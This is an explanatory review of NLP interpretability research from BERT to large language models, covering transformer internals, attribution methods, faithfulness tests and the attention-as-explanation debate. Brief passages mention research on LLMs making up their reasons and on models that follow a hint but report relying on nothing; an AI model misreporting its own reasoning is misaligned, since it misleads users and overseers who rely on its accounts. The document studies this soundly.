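# How NLP interpretability research changed with the arrival of large language models

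## What was being explained, from BERT to large language models

Interpretability research in natural language processing (NLP, the part of computer science that deals with human language) tries to work out how a language model arrives at its output. Older NLP systems were easier to understand because engineers chose their features by hand, such as a word's part of speech or its place in the sentence's grammatical structure. A neural network learns its own features and represents them as long lists of unlabeled numbers. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (Belinkov and Glass, 2018) describes much of the early work as an effort to find out how neural networks capture the linguistic concepts that older systems used as features.

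In the BERT era, roughly 2018 to 2021, most NLP analysis dealt with BERT, which Google released in 2018, and similar models that encode a text for a fixed task. Researchers then moved to large language models (LLMs), which learn at large scale to predict the next piece of text and which people use by writing a prompt. Both kinds are transformers, a network design from 2017, so most of the vocabulary for describing them applies to both.

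### Inside a transformer

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 tokens, and it splits the sentence "The film was not good" into five, one for each word. For each token, the model looks up a vector, a list of numbers learned in training. The smaller of the two versions that Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) present in *BERT* uses vectors of 768 numbers.

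The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 12 in that version. The vector for a token at a given layer is its activation, or hidden state. At the bottom of the stack, the activation for "good" depends only on the word and its position. Higher up, the activation can also encode that "not" comes before the word.

Every layer has two parts, an attention block and a feed-forward network, which most of the literature calls an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Neither part overwrites the activation. Each one computes a vector and adds it on, so that, leaving aside a rescaling step:

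> activation after the layer = activation before it + attention output + MLP output

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output to it.

Attention is the only step that moves information from one token to another. An attention block has several heads that run in parallel, each with its own learned matrices. For every token, a head multiplies the activation by three of these matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To update "good", the head takes the dot product of the query for "good" with the key of each of the five tokens and scales the results to get five scores. The softmax function then divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all five exponentials,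 which gives attention weights that add up to one. If the scores were 0, 0, 0, 3 and 1, "not" would get a weight of about 78% and "good" itself about 11%. The head averages the five values using these weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix and adds the result to the residual stream of "good".

In an attention head, the queries and keys determine how much information moves from each token, while the value and output matrices separately determine what information moves. A plot of attention weights shows only the first of these.

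The MLP works on each token alone. Each of its neurons takes the dot product of the activation with one learned vector, applies a non-linear function, and uses the result to scale a second learned vector, which it adds to the residual stream. A neuron might, for example, respond to negated praise and push the model towards a negative verdict. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) give a reason to expect at least some neurons to be individually meaningful. The non-linear function acts on each neuron separately, which makes neurons natural units. The 768 numbers of the residual stream are not natural units in this sense, because one could rotate the whole space, adjust the matrices to match, and leave the model's behaviour unchanged.

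After its last layer, an LLM multiplies the last token's activation by one more matrix, the unembedding, to get a score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns these scores into probabilities. After "The film was not", the token "good" might get a high logit. Because the final activation is a sum, each logit is also a sum, with one term for each head, one for each MLP layer and one for the original token vector. Ferrando and colleagues point out that this lets researchers measure how much any component contributed directly to a prediction. A head can also affect the prediction indirectly, by changing what later layers receive.

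BERT and LLMs differ in which tokens a head can draw on. In BERT, a token can draw on those before and after it, so the activation for "film" can reflect "not". In GPT-style models, each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, so the activation for "film" can't reflect the words that follow. LLMs have otherwise kept the basic scheme. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, still presents the transformer in these terms and notes refinements such as Llama 3's, in which groups of heads share keys and values to save computation.

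### One label or a whole answer

BERT's developers trained it on unlabelled text with some of the tokens hidden, and had it predict 15% of the tokens from the context on either side. To turn the pretrained model into a sentiment classifier, a researcher adds one small output layer and continues training the whole network on labelled reviews, a step called fine-tuning. The added layer converts the final activation of a special marker at the start of the input into a label. Each task requires its own fine-tuned copy. Google published the pretrained weights, and Devlin and colleagues estimated that anyone using them could replicate all their results in at most an hour on one of Google's AI chips, or a few hours on a graphics processor.

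GPT-3, which Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) describe in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, removed the need for a separate fine-tuned copy for each task. The user states the task in the prompt as an instruction, often with worked examples (typically 10 to 100), without changing the model's weights. The same network could translate, answer trivia questions and do three-digit arithmetic. It was not always as good as a fine-tuned model, but on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA its accuracy rose from 64.3% with an instruction alone to 71.2% with examples, a record at the time for systems that answer without looking anything up.

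For the classifier, "why did the model do that?" is a fairly narrow question. The model outputs one label, so there is one score to explain, and the possible causes are the five words of the sentence. A number for each word could therefore pass as an answer.

An LLM asked for its opinion of the same review may write 200 tokens, each with its own probability distribution. The researcher first has to choose what to explain, such as the verdict, the tone or one odd adjective, and then which alternative to compare it with, because "why 'negative' and not 'positive'?" and "why 'negative' and not 'mixed'?" can have different answers. Each token the model writes also becomes input for later ones, so an early sentence may be the cause of a late one. The software also usually draws each token at random from its distribution, so the choice of any particular word is partly due to chance.

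With fine-tuned models, researchers could also look for explanations in the training data. Brown and colleagues warn that large models fine-tuned on narrow datasets can exploit spurious correlations, patterns that hold in the dataset but not elsewhere. If a classifier marks down every review that contains "not", the labelled reviews are the obvious place to look for the cause. A prompted model is not trained on a dataset for the task. Its instruction and examples are part of the input, so an explanation has to cover them as well as the review. It also has to account for the influence of a huge body of training text that outsiders often cannot see. But the same weights are used for every task, so a discovery about one attention head could hold for many uses of the model, although the head might also do different work in each.

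Researchers also have less access to the network itself. Singh, Inala and colleagues (2024) note in *Rethinking Interpretability in the Era of Large Language Models* that many LLMs are too large to run locally or are available only through a company's text interface, which provides no weights or gradients (the measure of how sensitive an output is to each part of the input). With only that interface, outsiders can do little except change the prompt and observe the answer. Most BERT-era methods need more access, so they are now used mainly inside the companies and by people who study LLMs with published weights.

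Size makes large language models hard to interpret even for researchers who have the weights. The smaller BERT has 12 layers of 12 heads, 144 in all, and about 37,000 MLP neurons. One person could patiently examine every head. GPT-3 has 96 layers of 96 heads, 9,216 in all, and about 4.7 million MLP neurons if it has the usual four per residual stream dimension.

An LLM, by contrast, can simply answer the question. Singh and colleagues see a large opportunity in this, because people can ask follow-up questions and get replies in ordinary language, but they also see an equally large risk that the model will make up its reasons.

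People also want different things from an explanation. Singh and colleagues distinguish local explanation, which accounts for a single output, from global explanation, which accounts for the model as a whole. A doctor who doubts one of a model's diagnoses needs a local explanation. Accounts of attention heads and neurons mostly contribute to global explanation, and their audience is small. Calderon and Reichart (2025), in *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, used an LLM to classify thousands of papers from the past decade and found that fields outside NLP rarely use explanations of a model's internal components.

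### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

An explanation can convince people and still be wrong about the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two properties that many papers had conflated. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, while faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output.

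Suppose a classifier has learned that short reviews tend to be negative, and labels "The film was not good" as negative because of its length. An explanation that highlights "not good" would be plausible but unfaithful, and its plausibility would make matters worse because nobody would look further. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and assumes the explanation is the model's actual reasoning.

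Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human raters cannot measure faithfulness. Raters need the explanation because they don't already understand the model, so they can only report whether it looks sensible. Nor does an explanation have to be faithful to help users. They imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the highlighted content words and would make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model works.

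What can a researcher test, then? Jacovi and Goldberg find three assumptions behind the existing tests:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. A method that explains two such models differently is therefore unfaithful.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Explanations that vary between near-identical cases are therefore suspect.
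- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and they contribute independently. Deleting the words that an explanation ranks highest should therefore change the output.

None of these assumptions is safe. Two programs can sort the same list by different methods, so the first is false as a general rule. The phrase "not good" is a counterexample to the third, since its two words don't contribute independently. Jacovi and Goldberg report that the field relies on these assumptions, mostly to prove by counterexample that some method is unfaithful, but they do not endorse them. They consider such proofs unproductive because every explanation simplifies, so it will always depart from the model on some input. They call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and propose instead to assess how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs.

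### Correlational and causal evidence

Suppose a researcher trains a small classifier, known as a probe, to predict from the model's activation for the word "good" whether the sentence contains a negation, and the probe is nearly always right. This is correlational evidence that the activation contains the information, but the model might never use it. To get causal evidence, the researcher has to remove the trace of "not" from the activation, keep everything else the same, and see whether the model's output changes.

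In an early study that combined probing with intervention, Giulianelli and colleagues trained probes to test whether a language model's hidden states encoded if a subject was singular or plural, which the model needs to choose between "is" and "are". They then nudged the hidden states in the direction that would make the probe more accurate, and the model's predictions improved. The study won the best paper award at the first BlackboxNLP workshop (Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen, 2019, *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP*), so researchers have been using interventions to check correlations for about as long as the field has been organised.

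Neural networks are unusually well suited to such experiments. A neuroscientist can alter a living brain only in limited ways, but a researcher with a model's weights can change any number in the model and run the same sentence again as often as necessary. Correlational evidence alone cannot establish faithfulness, because faithfulness concerns the computation that actually took place. An intervention gives stronger evidence, though strictly only for the change the researcher made and the inputs they tried.

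### Two communities and a short chronology

The NLP interpretability community consists of researchers with ties to the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) and the BlackboxNLP workshop. The mechanistic interpretability community came to language models later, through AI safety programmes, online forums and a series of papers known as Circuits. It often used methods similar to those of the NLP community.

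- 2016: NLP researchers were by now publishing focused analyses of linguistic structure in neural models, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*. Most of them studied recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word at a time.
- October 2018: Alishahi and colleagues held the first BlackboxNLP workshop, which drew 75 submissions and more than 600 sign-ups. Their report treats the transformer as a novelty that nobody understood very well. Google's BERT paper appeared in the same month.
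- 2020: OpenAI presented GPT-3 in May. ACL gave interpretability its own track at the main conference that year.
- December 2021: Elhage and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, took the Circuits approach from image models to transformers. They worked with toy models of at most two layers and no MLPs, and admitted to much less success in understanding MLPs.
- November 2022: OpenAI released ChatGPT, and prompting an LLM became something that the general public did.
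- December 2025: Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, announced that Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems.
- December 2026: Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported a similar shift at Anthropic, towards research that could help safety work at once or within 6 to 18 months.

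## Scoring the words of the input

When a classifier labels "The film was not good" as negative, an obvious way to explain the label is to score each word by how much it contributed. Researchers call these scores attributions, or saliency. As Saphra and Wiegreffe recount, NLP researchers borrowed many of the methods from computer vision, where they are used to score pixels. The methods use different definitions of contribution, and they can give different scores even for a model with only two input words.

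### How the methods divide the credit

Suppose a toy sentiment model has two inputs. The first, n, is 1 if the review contains "not" and 0 if it doesn't, and g does the same for "good". The output is positive for praise and negative for criticism:

> f = g − 2ng

Suppose a model outputs 1 for "good", 0 for "not", and −1 for "not good". How much of that −1 is due to each word?

Gradient times input scores each input by multiplying its value by its gradient, the rate at which the output changes as that input increases slightly. The gradient is −2g for "not" and 1 − 2n for "good", so at n = g = 1 the scores are −2 and −1. They add up to −3, although the output is −1. In a real model each word is a vector, and its score is the dot product of that vector with its gradient. The method needs little compute, since one backward pass through the network yields the gradients for every word.

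A gradient describes only small changes, so it can miss a contribution altogether. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit for an output that depends on nothing else. Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline input x′ that stands for the absence of information. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input x and averages the gradients along the way:

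> score of input i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

For text, the usual baseline in their experiments sets the word vectors to zero. In the toy model, the path runs from n = g = 0 to n = g = 1, with both inputs equal to α at each point. The gradient for "not" is −2α, which averages −1, and the gradient for "good" is 1 − 2α, which averages 0. The scores are therefore −1 and 0, which sum to the output. In general, the scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, a program approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient computations.

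Completeness fixes the total of the scores but does not determine how to divide it among the inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues add further axioms, including one that two networks with the same output for every input must get the same scores, but they admit that some choices remain. If a function returns the smaller of two inputs, say 1 and 3, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the smaller one. A rival method from economics gives each input half, and they call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either result. They had turned to axioms because they could not think of an experiment that would distinguish a bad attribution method from a badly behaved model, or from the effects of feeding the model unnatural inputs.

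*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) presents LIME, which needs no gradients. LIME deletes random subsets of the words, records the model's output for each shortened text, and fits a linear model that predicts the output from which words are present. Each word's weight in the linear model is its score. Texts closer to the original count more in the fit, and the user sets a limit on how many words get a weight.

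The toy model has only four possible texts. If all four count equally, LIME gives the words scores of −1 and 0, the same as integrated gradients. If only the original and the two texts with one word missing count, the scores are −2 and −1, the same as gradient times input. LIME's scores therefore depend on a setting that controls how quickly a text's influence falls with distance from the original. With longer texts, LIME can try only a sample of the deletions, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that this sampling adds uncertainty.

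Still, these methods found real faults. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to examine a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy, and found that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Integrated gradients showed that a question classifier treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question.

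### The tests that damaged trust

*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) applies four scoring methods to one BERT model's classification of one film review. The name "eastwood" got the highest score of any word from one method, the lowest from two others (LIME and gradient times input) and a middling one from integrated gradients. A developer who suspected the model of relying on famous names could not tell from these scores whether it did.

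Researchers therefore needed a way to test the methods themselves. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that, at a minimum, an explanation of what a model has learned should change when that learning is destroyed. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the new saliency map with the original at each step. In a second test, they trained a new model on shuffled labels.

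Plain gradient maps changed substantially when layers were randomised. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, produced much the same map however many layers were random. Its maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no model. With integrated gradients and gradient times input, the outline of a bird in a picture stayed visible after several blocks of layers had been randomised, but the pattern of positive and negative scores lost all correlation with the original almost at once. Both methods multiply a gradient by the input, so the input remains visible even when the gradient is noise. In text, the length of each word's vector could have a similar effect.

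*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argued that the outcome of Adebayo's test depends on the task. When the images contained several objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation passed as well as plain gradients did. The paper still accepted the basic requirement that a saliency map depend on the model's weights. But the test can only reject methods, because a map can depend on the weights and still highlight the wrong things. By then saliency had lost enough credibility that Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" partly to distinguish the study of circuits from it.

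For text, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, assembled seven datasets in which annotators had marked the evidence for each answer. They also proposed two measures of faithfulness. Let m be the probability that the model gives to its original label, x the full text and r the words that an explanation selects:

> comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)
>
> sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

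If the selected words matter, removing them should lower the probability the model gives its original prediction, so comprehensiveness should be high. Sufficiency should be low if the selected words are enough to support the prediction, because keeping only those words should barely lower that probability. For methods that score every word, DeYoung and colleagues averaged the results over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words.

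On film reviews, attention weights agreed best with the annotators, scoring 0.417, against 0.385 for gradients, 0.280 for LIME and 0.259 for random scores. The three methods ranked in the opposite order on comprehensiveness, where LIME scored 0.187, gradients 0.142, attention 0.129 and random scores 0.058. In this case, attention gave the most plausible explanations but the least faithful of the three. LIME's lead in comprehensiveness was much larger on a fact-checking dataset, where it scored 0.212 and gradients scored 0.059. Attention scored 0.037 there, barely above the 0.034 for random scores.

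A review with half its words missing is unlike anything in the model's training data, and the model's output may change for that reason alone. Sundararajan and colleagues raised this worry about deletion tests in 2017. LIME probably also has an advantage on ERASER, because it learns its scores by deleting words and ERASER tests them the same way.

Bastings and colleagues tested scoring methods without deleting words, by inserting special tokens that determined the label. They enlarged each of three datasets by 20% with synthetic examples, made by adding these tokens to real texts. In the simplest version, a single token determined the label. In the second, that token counted only if another special token was also present, and in the third, the label depended on the order of two tokens. Models trained on the enlarged datasets scored at least 99.7% on test texts where only the inserted tokens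 predicted the label. Models trained on the original data scored 50%, so nothing else in those texts could have helped. Because the researchers knew which words mattered, they could count how many of them each method ranked at the top.

These are the shares for short film reviews, for BERT and for an LSTM, a type of recurrent network:

| Method | BERT: one token | BERT: token in context | BERT: ordered pair | LSTM: one token | LSTM: token in context | LSTM: ordered pair |
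|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of gradient vector | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Mean of gradient vector | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Integrated gradients, placeholder-token baseline | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
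| LIME, 3,000 samples | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

For BERT, the length of the gradient vector worked best, though some researchers had dismissed it because it cannot show whether a word counts for or against the label. Taking the mean of the vector's numbers instead cut the share of planted pairs found from 0.99 to 0.41. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline did no better than gradient times input, despite the axioms it satisfies. On the LSTM, gradient times input did well, while gradient length found only about half of the planted pairs. Each figure comes from a single training run, so small gaps would mean little, but the gaps here are large.

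LIME scored best on ERASER, but a plain gradient did best at finding shortcuts planted in BERT. ERASER measures how the output changes when words are removed, while the planted-shortcut test checks whether the tokens in a known rule rank highest. Bastings and colleagues therefore recommended using the gradient's length specifically when the model is BERT and the suspected shortcut is a simple combination of tokens. This is close to what Jacovi and Goldberg had asked for, a judgement of faithfulness for a given model and task.

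### Explaining a long answer

Integrated gradients was already being applied to generated text in 2017, when Sundararajan and colleagues used it on a translation system. They computed a separate set of scores for every output token and found that the English "morning" contributed most to the German "morgen". Each computation took 100 to 1,000 steps. At 100 steps per token, a 200-token answer from an LLM would require 20,000 gradient computations and produce 200 separate sets of scores. A translated word also has an obvious counterpart in the input, which a word in an essay usually lacks.

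The scores also depend on which alternative the researcher compares the output with. Suppose "was" adds 3 to the logit of "bad" and 3 to the logit of "dull", because either adjective could follow it. "Was" then scores 3 in an explanation of "bad" alone, but 0 in an explanation of why the model wrote "bad" rather than "dull", which scores the difference between the two logits. Both scores are correct, but heat maps seldom make clear which kind of explanation they show. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, add that noise can accumulate from one generated token to the next.

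Some researchers used gradients to study the network's internal activations instead of scoring input words. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect of changing an activation, and the Jacobian lens uses derivatives to interpret hidden states. Other researchers kept scoring the input and adapted their methods to long outputs.

One approach was to score whole passages instead of single words. A person who gives an LLM ten documents and a question mostly wants to know which document the answer came from, and LIME can easily be adapted to delete documents instead of words. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) attributes each generated token to every earlier token, including those the model wrote itself. Then, for each pair of sentences, it averages the scores between their tokens. The result can show that a conclusion depends on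 an earlier step of the model's own reasoning, which scoring only the prompt would miss.

Scoring passages brings a new difficulty, because an LLM may already know the answer without them. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) removes the source sentences that an explanation selected, has the model rewrite its text, and uses a second model to check whether the new text still implies the original claim. Removing the sentences had a limited effect for every method tested, since the model could supply the missing information from memory. A low score may therefore mean that the explanation is wrong or that the source was redundant.

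Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score back through the network. At each layer, it divides a neuron's score among the neurons that fed it, in proportion to their contributions. If a neuron has a score of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, they get 4 and 2. LRP had known weaknesses before it was applied to transformers. Sundararajan and colleagues had shown that it can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function. In *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019), an LRP map still showed a bird after several blocks of layers in an image network had been randomised.

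Transformers add another problem because an attention head multiplies attention weights by values, and both depend on the input. One solution is to treat the attention weights as constants and give all the credit to the values. In the toy model, this means holding n at 1, so f becomes −g. The scores still add up to the output of −1, but "good" gets all of it and "not" gets nothing, even though "not" reversed the prediction.

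Probabilistic attribution avoids the network's internals and scores each prompt token against the whole response. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, define the score as

> log [ P(response given the prompt) / P(response given the prompt with this token unknown) ]

The second probability is the response's average probability when each token in the vocabulary is put in that position, weighted by how likely the token is given the rest of the prompt. If the response has probability 0.20 with "not" in place and 0.05 on average without it, "not" scores log 4, or about 1.4. A negative score means the response would be more likely, on average, with other tokens in that position. Because the method uses the probability of the whole response, researchers don't have to choose an output token to explain. It compares the input token mostly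 with words that could plausibly stand there, whereas integrated gradients compares it with a row of zeros.

In one case, a small Llama model gave a garbled answer to a prompt that began with "Passage". The model split the word into "Pass" and "age", and "age" had a negative score. The model preferred "entence" in its place. The answer became coherent when the researchers changed the word to "Sentence", and even when they changed it to the nonsense word "Passentence".

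Computing Shilpika and colleagues' score requires going through the whole vocabulary for every prompt token. They report that the score matched or beat five other methods in most comparisons, but they used only seven prompts, and no model had more than about 1.7 billion parameters.

### Old tests on new models

The ERASER measures have lasted best. Shilpika and colleagues use both, along with a deletion curve and a check on whether the scores predict how much the output changes. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) runs nearly the same two tests, which it calls "disruption" and "recovery", on models of up to 32 billion parameters. It replaces the vectors of the top-ranked tokens with zeros and measures how far the probability of the correct next token falls, then does the same with all the other tokens. Ordinary text never produces a row of zero vectors, so the objection from 2017 still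 applies.

Huang and Chan examine a softer version of these tests, which keeps or removes each token at random with a probability set by its score. They find that it favours methods that assign high scores. Suppose two methods rank four words in the same order, one with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 and the other with 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. When the test keeps words according to these scores, the first method retains three words on average and the second retains one, so the first looks better even though both rank the words identically. Huang and Chan correct this by raising each method's scores to a power that makes all methods keep the same share of words. The ranking of methods still depended on the test after this correction. Their own gradient method did well on comprehensiveness with Llama and Mistral models, but no method dominated on sufficiency.

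Adebayo's checks are also still used. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a reporting checklist, requires both weight and label randomisation and describes them as necessary but not sufficient. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the weight test to an image model. The label test is harder to apply to a prompted LLM, which has no labelled dataset for the task and so no labels to shuffle.

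Planting a shortcut has become easier in one respect, because a researcher can put the cue in the prompt without training a model on it. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) gives a model a question and a text that hints at a particular answer, and has the model state which outside information it relied on. It then compares this statement with the text's measured influence. A model that follows the hint but reports "none" makes an omission error, and one that names a hint that had no influence makes a false attribution.

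## Attention weights and the argument over whether they explain anything

Attention weights seemed easier to use as an explanation than any attribution score, because the model already computes them. Heat maps of these weights often highlight sensible words, but results on ERASER's film reviews showed that a heat map can be plausible without being very faithful. In 2019, three pairs of NLP researchers disagreed about whether these heat maps show why a model made its prediction.

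Their experiments used a design older than the transformer. A recurrent network, usually an LSTM that reads the text in both directions, produces a hidden state for each word. A single attention layer gives each hidden state a weight and computes the weighted average, which a classifier turns into a label. Such a model produces one set of weights for a text, whereas each attention head in a transformer produces a set for every token.

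### Different weights, same prediction

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if attention weights explain predictions, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. They tested both ideas on tasks that included film reviews, news topics, diagnoses in hospital records and question answering.

Jain and Wallace measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings put every pair of words in the same order and 0 when they have no relation. Between attention weights and gradients, τ averaged 0.37 on IMDb film reviews, meaning the two rankings agreed on about 69% of word pairs, compared with 50% by chance. On newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball, τ was only about 0.1. When they replaced the LSTM with a layer that processes each word separately, τ rose to about 0.65 on both datasets.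 They did not treat gradients as the truth, but on nearly every dataset, gradients and a second measure, the effect of leaving out one word at a time, agreed with each other better than attention agreed with either.

Jain and Wallace also tested whether very different attention weights could produce nearly the same output. They kept a text's hidden states fixed and searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the output by no more than 0.01. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the new ones highlighted "was", but the model still gave a positive label a probability of 0.01. Randomly shuffling that review's weights changed the output by a median of 0.006. They found such alternative weights for many texts in every dataset. The main exception was the records of patients with diabetes, where a few words are enough to identify the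 diagnosis and moving attention away from them did change the prediction.

Attention weights can have little effect on a prediction because the LSTM has already put the sentiment of the whole review into the hidden state for each word. Suppose the review is negative and each hidden state on its own would give a sentiment score of −2. Any set of weights that adds up to one then also gives −2, regardless of which words get the most weight.

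The results in *Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) fit this account. Serrano and Smith used a less demanding test, which checked only whether the weights rank the hidden states correctly by importance to the decision, whatever those states contain. They took classifiers that sort reviews by rating or questions by topic, set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest and ran the classifiers again. Their main recurrent model attends to whole sentences at its last step. In 8% to 12% of texts, removing the most-attended sentence changed this model's decision but removing a random sentence did not. The reverse was rarer. In 84% to 90% of texts, neither removal changed the decision. That alone is not strong evidence against attention, since a reviewer may complain in several sentences, any one of which is enough to support the same decision.

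Their next test, which was harder to dismiss, removed items from the top of a ranking downwards until the decision changed, so a better ranking needs fewer removals. In every model with an encoder (the part that mixes information between words before the attention layer), ranking by gradients needed fewer removals than ranking by attention at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more. The number of removals also depended heavily on the encoder. Recurrent models often kept their decision until much of the text was gone. Models whose hidden states drew on at most two neighbours on each side changed their decision sooner, and models with no encoder sooner still. In models with no encoder, attention ranked items about as well as gradients or better. Much of the trouble therefore came from treating a weight on a hidden state as a weight on a word.

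### Four tests in reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the comparison with gradients but objected to the search for alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had searched separately for each text and treated the weights as numbers that could be set independently of the rest of the model. In a real model, the weights come from an attention layer trained together with the other parts, so perhaps no trained model would ever produce the alternatives, as Jain and Wallace had themselves mentioned. Wiegreffe and Pinter added that attention offers one explanation, not necessarily the only one. They then ran four tests with the same kind of LSTM.

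The first test fixed all the weights at the same value. On the diabetes records, the F1 score (which combines the share of true cases a model finds with the share of its findings that are right) fell from 0.775 to 0.706. On the hockey and baseball posts, it fell only from 0.942 to 0.934. Shuffling the weights proves little if a model hardly needs attention, so Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped both of their news datasets. The hockey and baseball posts were also where Jain and Wallace had found the lowest correlations.

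For the second test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained the same model from eight random starting points to see how much attention weights vary by chance. The weights hardly changed on short film reviews (the SST dataset) but varied widely for patients without diabetes, which makes the very different weights that Jain and Wallace found for those patients less impressive.

In the third test they passed the LSTM's weights to a small network that sees each word on its own. If the weights were arbitrary, they should not help it. In the fourth, they trained a complete second model to imitate the first one's predictions while moving its attention weights as far away as possible. The table gives the F1 score of the small network with weights from each source:

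| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the small network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Imitating model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The small network performed better with the LSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself, so the LSTM's weights do pick out words that are useful for the task. This doesn't show that the weights are faithful, because a word can be useful for the task without having driven this LSTM's decision. The small network did much worse with the imitating model's weights on three of the four datasets.

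Even so, one imitating model scored 0.906 on IMDb, as good as the original, with attention weights that differed from the original's by 0.405 on a scale with a maximum of about 0.69. Wiegreffe and Pinter conceded that this should worry anyone who wants attention to give the one faithful account of a prediction. But the result isn't conclusive, because the imitator is a different network and its weights might accurately reflect a different computation. The result counts against attention only if one accepts the first assumption on Jacovi and Goldberg's list, that two models with the same predictions must use the same reasoning process.

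Jain and Wallace's *Attention is not Explanation* and Wiegreffe and Pinter's *Attention is not not Explanation* disagreed less about the facts than their titles suggest. Both found that an LSTM's attention weights can change a great deal with little effect on its predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter defended attention mainly as a plausible explanation, and Jain and Wallace had not tested plausibility. Other researchers then tried to make attention a better explanation by using sparser weights or extra training objectives. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists several of these attempts and cites Bastings and Filippova, who asked why researchers should worry about whether attention is faithful when saliency methods already exist to explain predictions.

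### A weight is not a contribution

Attention weights in transformers have a further problem, because they do not reflect the length of the value vectors they multiply. Suppose "was" gets a weight of 0.8 and has a value vector of length 0.1, while "not" gets a weight of 0.2 and has a value vector of length 2. Their contributions have lengths of 0.08 and 0.4. A heat map of the weights would show "was" as four times as important as "not", although "not" contributes five times as much.

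Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring a word's contribution by the length of its value vector after the output matrix, multiplied by its attention weight. Including the vector's length matters in practice because lengths vary widely, from 0.96 to 12.66 in one head of BERT. BERT appears to reduce the contribution of common words through these lengths rather than through the attention weights. Rarer words tended to have longer vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75), while attention weights had almost no relation to word frequency (0.06).

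Human annotations also provided an outside check. In a German-to-English translation model, attention should link each English word to the German word it translates, and annotators had marked the correct links. The best layer had an error rate of 29.8% using weights alone and 25.0% with vector lengths included, compared with 28.4% for fast_align, a standard word-alignment program. But lengths leave out direction, so a heat map based on length would highlight two contributions of length 0.4 that point in opposite directions, even though they cancel out.

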